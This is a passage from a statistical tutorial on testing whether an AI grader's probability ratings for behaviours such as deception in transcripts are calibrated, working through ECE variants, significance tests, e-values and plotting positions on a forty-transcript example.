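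The usual version of the ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, had a substantial bias, and it was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With 200 cases, a score of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence scores were distributed. Even with 5,000 cases, the score of a perfectly calibrated model could be off by 2 points. Equal-sized bins consistently had less bias than bins of equal width. (Roelofs and colleagues square the gaps and take the root of the average, which gives large gaps more weight. By that measure, the grader in our example scores 0.132 instead of 0.125.)

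They also found that, with false alarms held at 5%, a researcher with fewer than 500 cases could reliably detect a miscalibration only if it exceeded 10%. Detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is their own method, which starts with a few equally filled bins and adds more as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from each bin to the next. It had the least bias in the realistic simulations. In our example, the frequencies already rise across the four groups, so the rule gives no reason to merge any, and the score stays the same.

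The other is an older debiased estimator from weather forecasting. It subtracts from each squared gap an estimate of the part due to chance, f(1 − f)/(m − 1), where f is the observed frequency in a bin with m cases. In the forty transcripts, the squared gaps average 0.0175 and the chance parts average 0.0239, so the estimate is −0.006. A true squared error can't be negative, so a researcher would report zero. This is a useful correction to the alarming 0.125, but it isn't evidence of good calibration, because at this sample size the chance variation in the estimate is about as large as the miscalibration it is meant to detect.

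Removing the bias corrects the average over many samples, but a researcher has only one sample, and its noise remains. This is the main limit of both methods at n = 40. Roelofs and colleagues found that the variance depended little on the choice of estimator. Their image classifiers gave mostly high confidence scores, so the sizes of the biases they measured may not carry over to a grader.

### Estimating the error on held-out cases

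The ECE is too high partly because the same outcomes determine both whether the grader's probabilities look too low or too high in each bin and by how much. A chance excess of positives in a bin therefore always counts as an error.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps. They divide the cases into five parts, fit a calibration curve to four of them, and use it to guess whether each stated probability in the fifth part is too low or too high. If the guess is "too low", the case contributes its outcome (1 or 0) minus its stated probability. If the guess is "too high", it contributes the probability minus the outcome. They repeat this for each part and average the contributions. Because the guess never uses the case's own outcome, noise is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. A wrong guess can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate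 is no higher than the true error.

A simple version of this works for the forty transcripts. We leave out each transcript in turn and use the other nine in its group to judge whether the stated probability is too low or too high. If it looks too low, we record the left-out transcript's outcome minus the stated probability; if it looks too high, we record the stated probability minus the outcome. The average is again 0.125, because in all four groups the direction is the same whichever transcript is left out. But a calibrated grader would now average zero across samples instead of 0.093, and it would reach 0.125 in about 16% of samples instead of 30%. The held-out estimate is therefore a better basis for judging the grader than the ordinary ECE, though a score that a calibrated grader would reach 16% of the time is still far from strong evidence of miscalibration.

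Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be unbiased for every possible true error, even in a very simple case. Suppose a grader rates everything at 0.5 and the true rate is θ, so its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ. No polynomial has a corner, but |θ − 0.5| has one at θ = 0.5, so the estimator's expected value cannot equal the true error for every θ.

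V-ECE was tested on 176 yes-or-no classifiers with roughly 900 to 10,000 cases each, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Versions of V-ECE overestimated the average gap in 13% to 34% of trials, while most estimators that used the same cases for both steps overestimated it in 69% to 98%. All of these tests used far more than forty cases. With only forty, each of the dozens of decision-tree models that the recommended version fits would have about 28 transcripts to learn from. The method also replaces negative estimates with zero, which can push the average above the true value by up to about the size of the sampling noise. This hardly matters in large samples, but with forty outcomes the noise is considerable.

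### Consistency bars

Instead of correcting the score, a researcher can add to the diagram the range in which a calibrated grader's points would fall. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced such ranges for weather forecasts and named them consistency bars. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Keep the grader's stated probabilities and discard the real outcomes.
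2. For each transcript, draw an artificial outcome that is positive with the stated probability.
3. Sort the transcripts into the same bins and compute the frequency of positives in each.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and for each bin mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the frequencies.

The artificial outcomes are generated by assuming the grader is calibrated, so a real point outside its bar would be surprising under that assumption. In our example, all transcripts in a bin have the same rating, so we can calculate the bars from the binomial distribution without simulation.

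| Stated probability | Observed positives | 95% consistency bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 10 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0.6 | 5 of 10 | 3 to 9 |
| 0.9 | 7 of 10 | 7 to 10 |

All four observed counts lie inside their bars, although the last is at the edge. If the grader is calibrated, that group will have between 7 and 10 positives almost 99% of the time. The coverage is higher than 95% because counts are whole numbers, and a bar from 8 to 10 would cover only 93%.

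The bars are a clear improvement on a diagram without them, where readers look first at how far each point is from the diagonal. But they are easy to misread, because a point inside its bar, like a non-significant test result, is only weak evidence of calibration. If the true rate in the top group were 70%, the count would still fall inside the bar 65% of the time.

The other misreading arises when a diagram has many bars, because each bar allows for chance only in its own bin. If ten bars each cover exactly 95%, a calibrated grader will have at least one point outside its bar 40% of the time. In the four-bin example, the bars' extra coverage keeps this figure to about 5%.

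### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a diagram that doesn't require choosing bins. They named it CORP for its claimed consistency, optimality and reproducibility, and for the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm that produces it. It assumes only that the calibration curve never decreases, meaning that a higher rating never goes with a lower chance of the behaviour. Isotonic regression then finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the outcomes.

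The algorithm starts with the observed frequency at each distinct stated probability, ordered from the lowest probability to the highest. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two groups and gives both their combined frequency. It repeats this until no frequency is lower than the one before it. If the group at 0.6 had contained three positives instead of five, its frequency would have been 0.3, lower than the 0.4 of the group before it. The algorithm would have combined them into a group of twenty with seven positives, and the curve would have been flat at 0.35 between the two ratings. In the actual data, the frequencies rise from 0.2 to 0.7 and never fall, so the CORP diagram has the same four points as the ordinary one, joined by straight lines.

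CORP also gives a measure of miscalibration. It compares the Brier score of the stated probabilities with the Brier score after replacing each one with the value of the fitted curve:

miscalibration = Brier score of original ratings − Brier score of fitted ratings.

For the forty transcripts this is 0.2325 − 0.2150 = 0.0175. In the first section, averaging the squared gaps gave the same number. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the two methods always give the same result when the observed frequencies already rise in order.

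Whether 0.0175 is large depends on what a calibrated grader would score by chance. Its expected squared gap in a group of ten is p(1 − p)/10, which averages 0.0158 over the four groups. Pooling neighbouring groups that come out in the wrong order lowers this slightly, to about 0.015. A calibrated grader would score 0.0175 or more about a third of the time, so this measure provides no more evidence against the grader than the ECE did.

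CORP makes the diagram reproducible but does not remove the upward bias in the miscalibration score. The fitted curve always matches the outcomes at least as well as the stated probabilities do, so the score is never negative, and it is zero only if every fitted frequency equals the stated probability. The curve can also mislead at its ends if every transcript has a different rating. Whenever the highest-rated transcript shows the behaviour, isotonic regression estimates the true frequency there as 100%, sometimes from a single outcome.

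Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CORP with ordinary binning in simulations where they knew the true curve. CORP's estimates had the smallest average squared error at every sample size in the main comparison, although binning with very few bins did slightly better when the true curve was nearly flat. The smallest samples had 128 cases. The true curve for the forty transcripts could plausibly be nearly flat, as the next method shows. Cumulative plots, which the next section covers, avoid bins in a different way.

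### Bands for the whole curve

Consistency bars and the CORP score concern what a calibrated grader would produce. A confidence band is more useful because it shows which calibration curves are compatible with the outcomes. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) describes a band that contains the entire true curve with at least 95% probability. This guarantee holds at any sample size, provided that the outcomes are independent and the curve never decreases.

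The method combines exact binomial bounds from many overlapping groups. For example, 6 of the 20 transcripts rated 0.1 or 0.3 are positive. Because the curve never decreases, the true rate at 0.1 cannot exceed the average true rate of these twenty. An upper bound from 6 of 20 therefore also holds for the rate at 0.1, and it is lower than the bound from the ten transcripts at 0.1 alone. By the same reasoning, a lower bound from any run of neighbouring ratings applies to the highest rating in the run and to everything above it. The method computes both bounds for every run and keeps the tightest ones at each point.

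All of these bounds must hold at once, so each needs a very small chance of failing. With N distinct ratings there are N(N + 1)/2 runs and two bounds for each, so the method divides the permitted 5% by N² + N. The forty transcripts have four distinct ratings, which gives twenty bounds with a 0.25% chance of failure each. The resulting band is:

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | 95% band for the true rate |
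|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 1% to 63% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 7% to 76% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 16% to 87% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 28% to 97% |

The diagonal lies inside the band from the lowest rating to the highest, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration. A horizontal line at 45% also stays inside the band throughout, so with only these forty outcomes, this method cannot rule out a grader whose ratings contain no information about which transcripts are deceptive.

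This band is unusually conservative. In simulations with 512 to 32,768 cases, it contained the true curve in more than 99.8% of trials when that curve never decreased, against a target of 95%. Less conservative methods would give a narrower band, but they either need stronger assumptions about the curve's shape or don't guarantee coverage. Dimitriadis and colleagues state that the bands need at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably narrow.

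With enough data, the same method can support a positive claim of calibration. One example tested a model that predicts low birth weight on a million births not used to fit the model. For a predicted risk of 5%, the band for the true risk ran from 4.6% to 6.7%. The band shows how far the model could be from calibrated at each prediction, which is the information required for an equivalence test.

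The assumption that the curve never decreases is reasonable for most graders, but not guaranteed. Roelofs and colleagues justify it for classifiers based on how classifiers are trained, but this argument does not clearly extend to a language model that writes its confidence as text. For example, some of the judges that Qi and colleagues tested were more confident when they were wrong. A violation can be detected when the lower limit of the band rises above the upper one, but this check also needs a large sample. In simulations with 512 cases, it detected even the most strongly non-monotonic curve only 1% of the time.

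## Which tests of calibration work with forty outcomes?

This section covers four standard significance tests, each of which measures how surprising the outcomes would be if the grader were calibrated (the null hypothesis). Their p-values on the forty transcripts range from 0.017 to 0.69 because each test is sensitive to a different kind of error.

### Comparing the totals

The simplest test compares the number of positives with the number that the grader's probabilities imply. If the grader is calibrated, the expected number is the sum of the stated probabilities, and the test statistic is

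z = (positives − Σ pᵢ) / √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

For the forty transcripts, the expected number of positives is 19 and the standard deviation is √6.3, or 2.51. There were 18, so z = −0.40 and the p-value is 0.69. The test gives no evidence that the average is wrong.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in this test. The two low groups had two more positives than expected and the two high groups had three fewer, which leaves a net difference of only one. Bröcker (2022) warns in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* that forecasts that are right only on average are generally inadequate for making decisions.

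### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed a test in 1980 that prevents this cancelling by squaring the error in each group. For a group g with n_g transcripts, O_g positives and E_g expected positives, the statistic is

HL = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / [E_g(1 − E_g/n_g)].

The four groups contribute 1.11, 0.48, 0.42 and 4.44, for a total of 6.45. In large samples, a calibrated grader's total follows a chi-square distribution. With 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.17.

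The number of degrees of freedom is easy to get wrong. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, explain that it equals the number of groups if the probabilities were not fitted to the outcomes, and is two lower if they were. Software for checking fitted regression models may subtract the two automatically. In our example, subtracting two would give a p-value of 0.04, which would wrongly count as significant evidence against the grader.

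Squaring also removes the direction of each error. The forty transcripts have too many positives at low ratings and too few at high ones, but the test would give the same result if errors of the same size went in a mix of directions. It can detect any pattern of errors across the groups, so it is less sensitive to overconfidence than a test designed to detect overconfidence.

The result also depends on how the transcripts are grouped. Different ways of merging neighbouring groups of the forty transcripts into two or three bins give p-values from 0.10 to 0.43. Henzi and colleagues tested predictions of credit card defaults for 6,000 customers in Taiwan, grouped the same predictions in 80 reasonable ways, and got p-values from almost 0 to 0.91. With ten bins of roughly equal size, four ways of handling tied predictions gave 0.00, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.67. Ties are a serious problem for graders too,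 because language models tend to state round numbers.

If every transcript has a different rating, making each one its own group avoids the choice of bins, but Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, explains that the chi-square distribution doesn't hold for groups this small. For the forty transcripts, the statistic is 69.4, which would have a p-value of 0.003 under a chi-square distribution with 40 degrees of freedom. For a calibrated grader with these ratings, the statistic has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12.3. Standardizing with these values gives z = 2.39 and a p-value of 0.017. Ebrahim compared about 30 tests on simulated data, and two standardized statistics of this kind were among the most powerful that controlled the false-alarm rate. He was checking fitted regression models, though,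 so the ranking may be different for graders.

### Spiegelhalter's test

Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, cite a 1986 paper by Spiegelhalter for testing the calibration of forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. Spiegelhalter's test compares the Brier score with the score a calibrated grader would expect. For a transcript rated p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). The actual squared error exceeds this by (1 − 2p)(y − p), where y is the outcome. Adding up these differences and dividing by their standard deviation gives

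z = Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √[Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

A calibrated grader with the ratings in our example would have an expected Brier score of 0.1575, but the actual score was 0.2325. Over forty transcripts, the squared errors add up to 3.0 more than expected. The standard deviation of that sum is 1.26, so z = 2.38 and the p-value is 0.017.

The factor 1 − 2p is positive for ratings below 0.5 and negative for ratings above it. Extra positives at low ratings and missing positives at high ratings therefore both increase z, whereas they cancel each other in the comparison of totals. A large positive z indicates overconfidence, and a large negative z indicates underconfidence.

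The same factor makes the test miss other faults. The factor is zero at p = 0.5, so errors at that rating don't affect the result. Errors can also cancel when the grader's ratings are all too high. The first section described a grader that rated ten transcripts at 0.1, none of them positive, and ten at 0.9, eight of them positive. Both ratings were ten points too high, but Spiegelhalter's z is zero.

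### Cox's slope

Another test for overconfidence compares the slope b of the logistic regression in the first section with 1, its value for a calibrated grader. Held and Meyer attribute this test to a 1958 paper by Cox. For the forty transcripts, the fitted line has an intercept of −0.17 and a slope of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.22 for the slope. The slope is about 2.3 standard errors below 1, which gives a p-value of 0.019.

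Unlike the other tests, this one estimates how large the miscalibration is. On the fitted line, a rating of 0.9 corresponds to a true rate of about 71%. But the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.05 to 0.92, so the overconfidence could be slight or so severe that the ratings are almost uninformative.

With so few outcomes, the p-value depends on the version of the test. The 0.019 comes from a standard error estimated at the fitted slope. Using the standard error for a calibrated grader (0.31) gives 0.09. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the restriction b = 1, gives 0.03. These three versions agree in large samples. A likelihood-ratio test of the intercept and slope together gives 0.10. This p-value is higher because the test also checks for errors in the average, and there is little sign of those here.

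Cox's method fits a straight line, so it can miss a bend in the calibration curve. Suppose the true rate is 12% for ratings of 0.1 and 0.3, and 83% for ratings of 0.6 and 0.9. If the grader used the four ratings equally often, the fitted line would have an intercept near 0 and a slope of about 1.05, even with unlimited data. Bröcker showed the same weakness with simulated forecasts of an average value. After he adjusted miscalibrated forecasts so that a straight line could not improve them, a regression test had almost no power to detect the remaining errors.

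### Choosing a test before seeing the outcomes

The table below shows how likely each of three tests is to reject calibration when a grader gives each of our four ratings to ten transcripts. We calculated these chances from the binomial distribution, using cut-offs that keep the false alarm rate at about 5% or less.

| True rates at ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 | Total count | Hosmer-Lemeshow | Spiegelhalter |
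|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% (calibrated) | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% (overconfident) | 8% | 56% | 60% |
| 0%, 10%, 40%, 70% (ratings all too high) | 74% | 58% | 6% |
| 12%, 12%, 83%, 83% (bent curve) | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The best test depends on how the grader is miscalibrated. Spiegelhalter's test has a slight advantage when the grader is overconfident, but it is nearly useless when the ratings are all too high. The total count does well only when the ratings are all too high. Hosmer-Lemeshow has some power in all three cases, though it does unusually well here because the grader uses only four ratings, which provide natural groups.

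The four tests can disagree on the forty transcripts without contradicting each other. The data suggest overconfidence, and the two tests aimed at overconfidence give the smallest p-values. But a researcher who runs all four and reports only the smallest p-value will raise too many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which here gives 4 × 0.017, or about 0.07. That is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the researcher had chosen Spiegelhalter's test before seeing any outcomes, its p-value of 0.017 would not need this correction.

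The choice of test should depend on which fault matters most or seems most likely. Language models often state confidences near 100%, so overconfidence is a reasonable fault to test for by default, and a team could plan to use Spiegelhalter's test or Cox's slope. If the team will use the ratings to estimate how common a behaviour is, a test of the total count is better. Ebrahim recommends combining several powerful tests with a visual check of a calibration plot, which is sensible as long as the team decides in advance which tests to run and corrects for the number of tests.

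### Exact and simulated p-values

The p-values above rely on large-sample approximations, but calibration tests rarely need them. A computer can draw artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities, as it does for consistency bars, and calculate the test statistic for each of, say, 9,999 artificial samples. The p-value is then

(artificial statistics at least as extreme as the real one + 1) / (artificial samples + 1).

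Adding one counts the real data as one of the samples, so the p-value can never be zero. The method works equally well if every transcript has a different rating.

For the forty transcripts we can skip the simulation, because there are only 11⁴ = 14,641 possible combinations of positives in the four groups. We get the exact p-values in the last column by adding up the probabilities of the combinations at least as extreme as the one observed.

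| Test | Result | Large-sample p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | z = −0.40 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow | 6.45 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Spiegelhalter | z = 2.38 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Cox's slope, score version | z = −2.41 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The last row uses a version of Cox's test that doesn't require fitting a line, because the fitted slope has no finite value in simulated samples where every positive has a higher rating than every negative. The test adds up (y − p) times the log odds of p over all transcripts. The sign of the sum shows whether the data fit better with a slope above or below 1 when the intercept is 0.

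The exact p-value for the total count is higher because the count can only be a whole number. Any count other than 19 is at least as far from the expected value as 18 is, so the p-value is one minus the chance of exactly 19 positives.

The exact p-value for Spiegelhalter's test is close to the approximate one partly by luck. Surprising outcomes at ratings of 0.1 and 0.9 are rare but add a lot to the statistic, so its distribution has a long upper tail. The chance of a result at least as high as the observed one is 0.018, twice the 0.009 that the normal curve gives. The chance of an equally extreme low result is only 0.002, while the normal curve again gives 0.009, so the two errors mostly cancel in the two-sided p-value. A researcher who tested only for overconfidence would use the normal curve's upper tail alone and overstate the evidence.

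The approximation is worse for graders with extreme ratings. Suppose a grader rates forty transcripts at 0.99 and two of them do not show the behaviour. When all ratings are equal, Spiegelhalter's test and the total count give the same two-sided result, here |z| = 2.54 and p = 0.011. But the exact p-value is 0.061. Exact or simulated p-values should therefore be the standard choice for small samples.

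### Plotting the cumulative differences

None of the four tests shows where on the scale the errors lie. In *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, Tygert (2020) describes a plot that does this without bins. It sorts the transcripts from the lowest rating to the highest and keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and ratings:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the first k transcripts.

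The plot shows C_k against k/n, the share of transcripts included so far. If the grader is calibrated, the line stays close to zero, apart from random variation. The slope over any stretch equals the average gap between outcomes and ratings there, so a rising line means the behaviour was more common than the ratings implied, and a falling line means it was less common.

Transcripts with the same rating have no natural order. Tygert originally ordered them at random, which adds meaningless wiggles to the line. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2022) gives a method that avoids random ordering. With only four ratings, we can simply calculate the total at the end of each group.

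| Ratings included | Share of transcripts | Positives minus expected | C_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | +1 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 50% | +2 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 75% | +1 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 100% | −1 | −0.025 |

The line rises over the first half of the transcripts and falls over the second, as it typically does for an overconfident grader. It falls by 0.05 over the last quarter, a slope of −0.2, which equals the observed 0.7 minus the stated 0.9.

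Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, summarize the plot with two numbers. The first is the line's largest distance from zero, here 0.05. The second is the line's range, here 0.075, which is its highest point minus its lowest, counting the starting point at zero. The range equals the largest total error over any run of neighbouring ratings, divided by n. In our example, that largest error is the shortfall of three positives in the groups at 0.6 and 0.9.

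To judge these numbers, one divides them by the standard deviation of the line's endpoint for a calibrated grader:

σ = √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / n,

which is 0.063 here. The results are 0.80 for the largest distance and 1.20 for the range. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give averages of 1.25 and 1.60 for calibrated forecasts in large samples, so our line strays less than a typical calibrated one. Tygert's formulas turn the two numbers into p-values of 0.82 and 0.80. The exact p-value for the largest distance, checked only at the ends of the four groups, is 0.72.

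The cumulative test misses the overconfidence because it gives an extra positive the same weight at every rating. Most of the chance variation comes from the groups rated 0.3 and 0.6, where outcomes are hard to predict, and this variation hides the more surprising errors at 0.1 and 0.9. Spiegelhalter's test gives those extreme ratings more weight.

Bröcker's simulations show a similar trade-off. His cumulative test, which uses the largest distance from zero, had a false-alarm rate of 3.6% to 4.5% with 91 yes-or-no forecasts, slightly below the intended 5%. When he distorted these forecasts with a sine curve while keeping their average right, a regression test had more power, especially with small samples and small distortions. But the cumulative test had good power in the case described earlier, where the regression test had almost none. The cumulative test is therefore most useful when a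 researcher has no particular fault in mind and the ratings are too varied to group.

One objection to the plot is that an ordinary reliability diagram is easier to read when there is plenty of data, and that it is hard to draw any conclusion from the line when there are few points. This is fair for our example, where the peak that suggests overconfidence is only two transcripts high. Tygert recommends drawing a triangle at the start of the plot, with a height of σ above zero, to show the size of chance variation. He also warns that a random line can seem to drift for short stretches, so readers should trust only long, steep slopes. In one of his simulations with 100 cases, the plot showed roughly the right error for ratings below 0.2 and above 0.8, and showed that there was too little data to detect errors in between. Ordinary diagrams of the same data were harder to interpret, but he calls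 the plot's overall advantage in that set of examples mild.

### Testing after every label

All the tests so far assume that the researcher fixes the number of labels in advance. But experts often label transcripts one at a time, and a team may want to stop as soon as the grader looks bad. Testing repeatedly makes it more likely that a calibrated grader will fail by chance. Suppose a calibrated grader rates every transcript at 0.9 and the team runs an exact one-sided test for too many misses at the 5% level. A single test after forty labels raises a false alarm 4% of the time. If the team instead tests after every label and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to 12%.

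E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. To construct one for a grader, the researcher picks an alternative probability q for each transcript, such as the true rate they would expect if the grader were overconfident. Each outcome then contributes a likelihood ratio:

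- q/p if the transcript shows the behaviour
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not.

If the grader is calibrated, the average of this ratio is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1. The running e-value is the product of the ratios so far. Henzi and colleagues compare it to the money of a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets against calibration at fair odds. If the grader is calibrated, the bettor will not gain on average.

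*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses Ville's inequality to show why looking early is safe. If the null hypothesis is true, the running product has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever reaching 20. A team can therefore check after every label and reject calibration as soon as the product reaches 20. The paper's tests are for forecasts of quantities, but the same inequality applies to yes-or-no outcomes.

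For the ten transcripts rated at 0.9, if the alternative is 0.7, each positive multiplies the e-value by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each miss multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Seven positives and three misses give 0.78⁷ × 3³, or about 4.6. For all forty transcripts, an alternative with a slope of 0.5 changes the ratings to 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75 and gives an e-value of 9.3, well short of 20. Dividing 1 by the e-value gives a valid but cautious p-value of 0.11, compared with 0.020 for Spiegelhalter's test. Even the best-fitting line, which a researcher could find only after seeing the outcomes, would give an e-value of just 10.5.

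This test loses power because it lets the team stop at any time. Suppose again that the grader rates every transcript at 0.9, and that the team uses 0.7 as the alternative and labels at most forty transcripts. The table compares this test with a single one-sided test run after forty labels.

| True rate | Single test after forty labels | E-value reaches 20 within forty labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56% | 41% |
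| 0.7 | 94% | 87% |

The e-value test often stops early when the calibration error is large. If the true rate is 0.7, the test rejects calibration by the 18th label slightly more than half the time, which saves the experts considerable work.

The researcher must choose q for each transcript before seeing its outcome, but can use earlier outcomes to do so. Henzi and colleagues fit a calibration curve to half of the cases by isotonic regression, use it to choose q for the other half, and average the results over many random splits. In their simulations with about 1,000 to 8,000 cases, this test rejected calibrated forecasts at most 1% of the time. However, it had less power than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, and they acknowledge that the loss of power is greatest below 2,000 cases. With forty labels, only twenty would be available to fit the curve, so fixing the alternative in advance is more practical.

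The order of the transcripts can also affect the result. If q depends on earlier outcomes, the order can change the final e-value, and Henzi and colleagues warn that choosing the most favourable order afterwards invalidates the test. With a fixed alternative, the final product is the same in any order, but the order still affects whether the product reaches 20 along the way. A team can avoid both problems by randomising the order before labelling begins.

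E-values are especially useful when a team might pay for more labels later. A team with an e-value of 9.3 after forty transcripts could label new ones, keep multiplying the e-value as the labels came in, and reject calibration as soon as the product reached 20. An ordinary p-value test would be invalid if the team collected more data because the first result was inconclusive.

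## What are plotting positions and what can they check?

The tests in the previous section are for yes-or-no outcomes, but some graders predict a quantity, such as the severity score experts will give a transcript or the rate at which a model will misbehave in a test. One way to check such predictions is to sort a set of values and compare each with its plotting position, the place it should take on average. The plotting position of the i-th smallest of n values is a cumulative probability that estimates the share of the whole population below that value.

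The obvious estimate, i/n, puts the largest value at 100%, which implies that no value could exceed it. Engineers and hydrologists have proposed many alternatives, and the Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *plotting position* lists five named formulas.

### Where i/(n+1) comes from

Suppose we draw n random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and sort them. The i-th smallest, U₍ᵢ₎, is at most u exactly when at least i of the n numbers are at most u. Each number is at most u with probability u, so the binomial formula gives

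P(U₍ᵢ₎ ≤ u) = Σ [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × u^j × (1 − u)^(n − j), summed over j from i to n.

This is the Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, and its mean is i/(n+1). The mean also follows from symmetry. The n numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, 1/(n+1), and the i-th number lies i gaps from 0.

The same result holds for any continuous quantity, such as flood size or a severity score. If we replace each measurement with the share of the population below it, the shares are uniform between 0 and 1, so the share below the i-th smallest measurement follows this Beta distribution.

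### What each formula is meant to get right

The best single number to plot from the Beta distribution depends on how errors are scored. Hosseini and Takemura (2014), in *An objective look at obtaining the plotting positions for QQ-plots*, show this with betting games. Two players each name a position for the i-th value and then learn the true share of the population below that value. The best choice is the median of the Beta distribution if the closer player wins a dollar, and the mean, i/(n+1), if each player pays the square of their error.

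Others want a position that is correct on the original scale of measurement. They average the i-th smallest measurement over many samples and use the share of the population below that average as the plotting position. This share depends on the shape of the distribution. With a single measurement, the average is the population mean, and 50% of a normal population lies below its mean, compared with 63% of an exponential one.

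Most of the proposals fit one general formula:

position = (i − a) / (n + 1 − 2a).

The denominator makes the positions symmetric, so the smallest value is as far above 0 as the largest is below 1. The constant a depends on the aim:

| Choice | a | Position of the smallest of 30 | What it is meant to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0 | 0.032 | The average share of the population below the value |
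| Median | none exact | 0.023 | Being too high and too low equally often |
| Blom | 0.375 | 0.021 | The average value in a normal distribution |
| Cunnane | 0.4 | 0.020 | A compromise across several distributions |
| Gringorten | 0.44 | 0.019 | The average value in a Gumbel distribution |
| Hazen | 0.5 | 0.017 | The middle of the value's own 1/n share |

The Gumbel distribution is a standard model for extremes such as a year's highest flood. The median has no simple formula for most ranks, but for the smallest value it is 1 − 0.5^(1/n). Hosseini and Takemura show that setting a = 0.307 approximates the median well at both ends of a large sample but less well around the tenth percentile. They see little practical need for an approximation because software can calculate the exact median quickly.

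### Is only one of them correct?

Lasse Makkonen, an engineer who studies extreme weather, argued in 2008 that i/(n+1) is the only correct plotting position for the i-th smallest of n measurements. If we take one more measurement, it is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places in the order, so the chance that it falls below the i-th smallest of the original n is exactly i/(n+1). Makkonen therefore considers the position a known probability, not an estimate, and says it holds "regardless of the parent distribution and the application".

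Erto and Lepore (2014), in *Plotting positions close to the exact unbiased solution*, reject this conclusion, as do several other groups. They agree with a 1984 review by Harter, which found that the right choice of formula depends mainly on the distribution and the purpose of the plot. One common purpose is to draw a straight line through the points on specially scaled paper and read off the distribution's parameters or its extreme values. To compare formulas for this use, Erto and Lepore simulated 10,000 samples of 5, 10 and 30 values from normal and Gumbel distributions and averaged three measures of squared error. The Weibull formula had the largest error in all six comparisons. With 30 normal values, its error was 0.041, compared with 0.019 for Blom's formula. With 30 Gumbel values, it was 0.088, compared with 0.045 for Gringorten's.

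This test favours the other formulas to some extent, because one of its three measures is the distance from the average value they are meant to match. But the other two measure how well the fitted line estimates the distribution, which is what people usually want from it. Makkonen's probability is exact, and both sides of the dispute can accept it, but it describes where the next measurement will fall, not how well a fitted line estimates the distribution. Both matter for graders, since a threshold for flagging transcripts depends on where the next score will fall, while forecasts of rare behaviour depend on a fitted line.

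### Checking forecasts of a quantity

Suppose a grader predicts the average severity score that a panel of experts will give each transcript. We can check its calibration only if it predicts a distribution for each score, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, rather than a single number.

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred. If the panel gives this transcript 7.5, the result is 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast mean, and the PIT value is 0.93. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, describe the standard check, which rests on the fact that a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. With plotting positions, the procedure is:

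1. Calculate the PIT value for each of the n cases.
2. Sort the values from smallest to largest.
3. Plot the i-th smallest against i/(n+1).
4. Around each position, mark the middle 95% of the Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. The dispute over formulas doesn't affect this plot much, because the average of the i-th smallest of n uniform values is i/(n+1), so Makkonen and those who want unbiased positions agree on the formula.

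With thirty cases, the intervals are wide:

| Rank among 30 PIT values | Position | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 to 0.116 |
| 8 | 0.258 | 0.123 to 0.423 |
| 15 | 0.484 | 0.313 to 0.657 |
| 23 | 0.742 | 0.577 to 0.877 |
| 30 | 0.968 | 0.884 to 0.999 |

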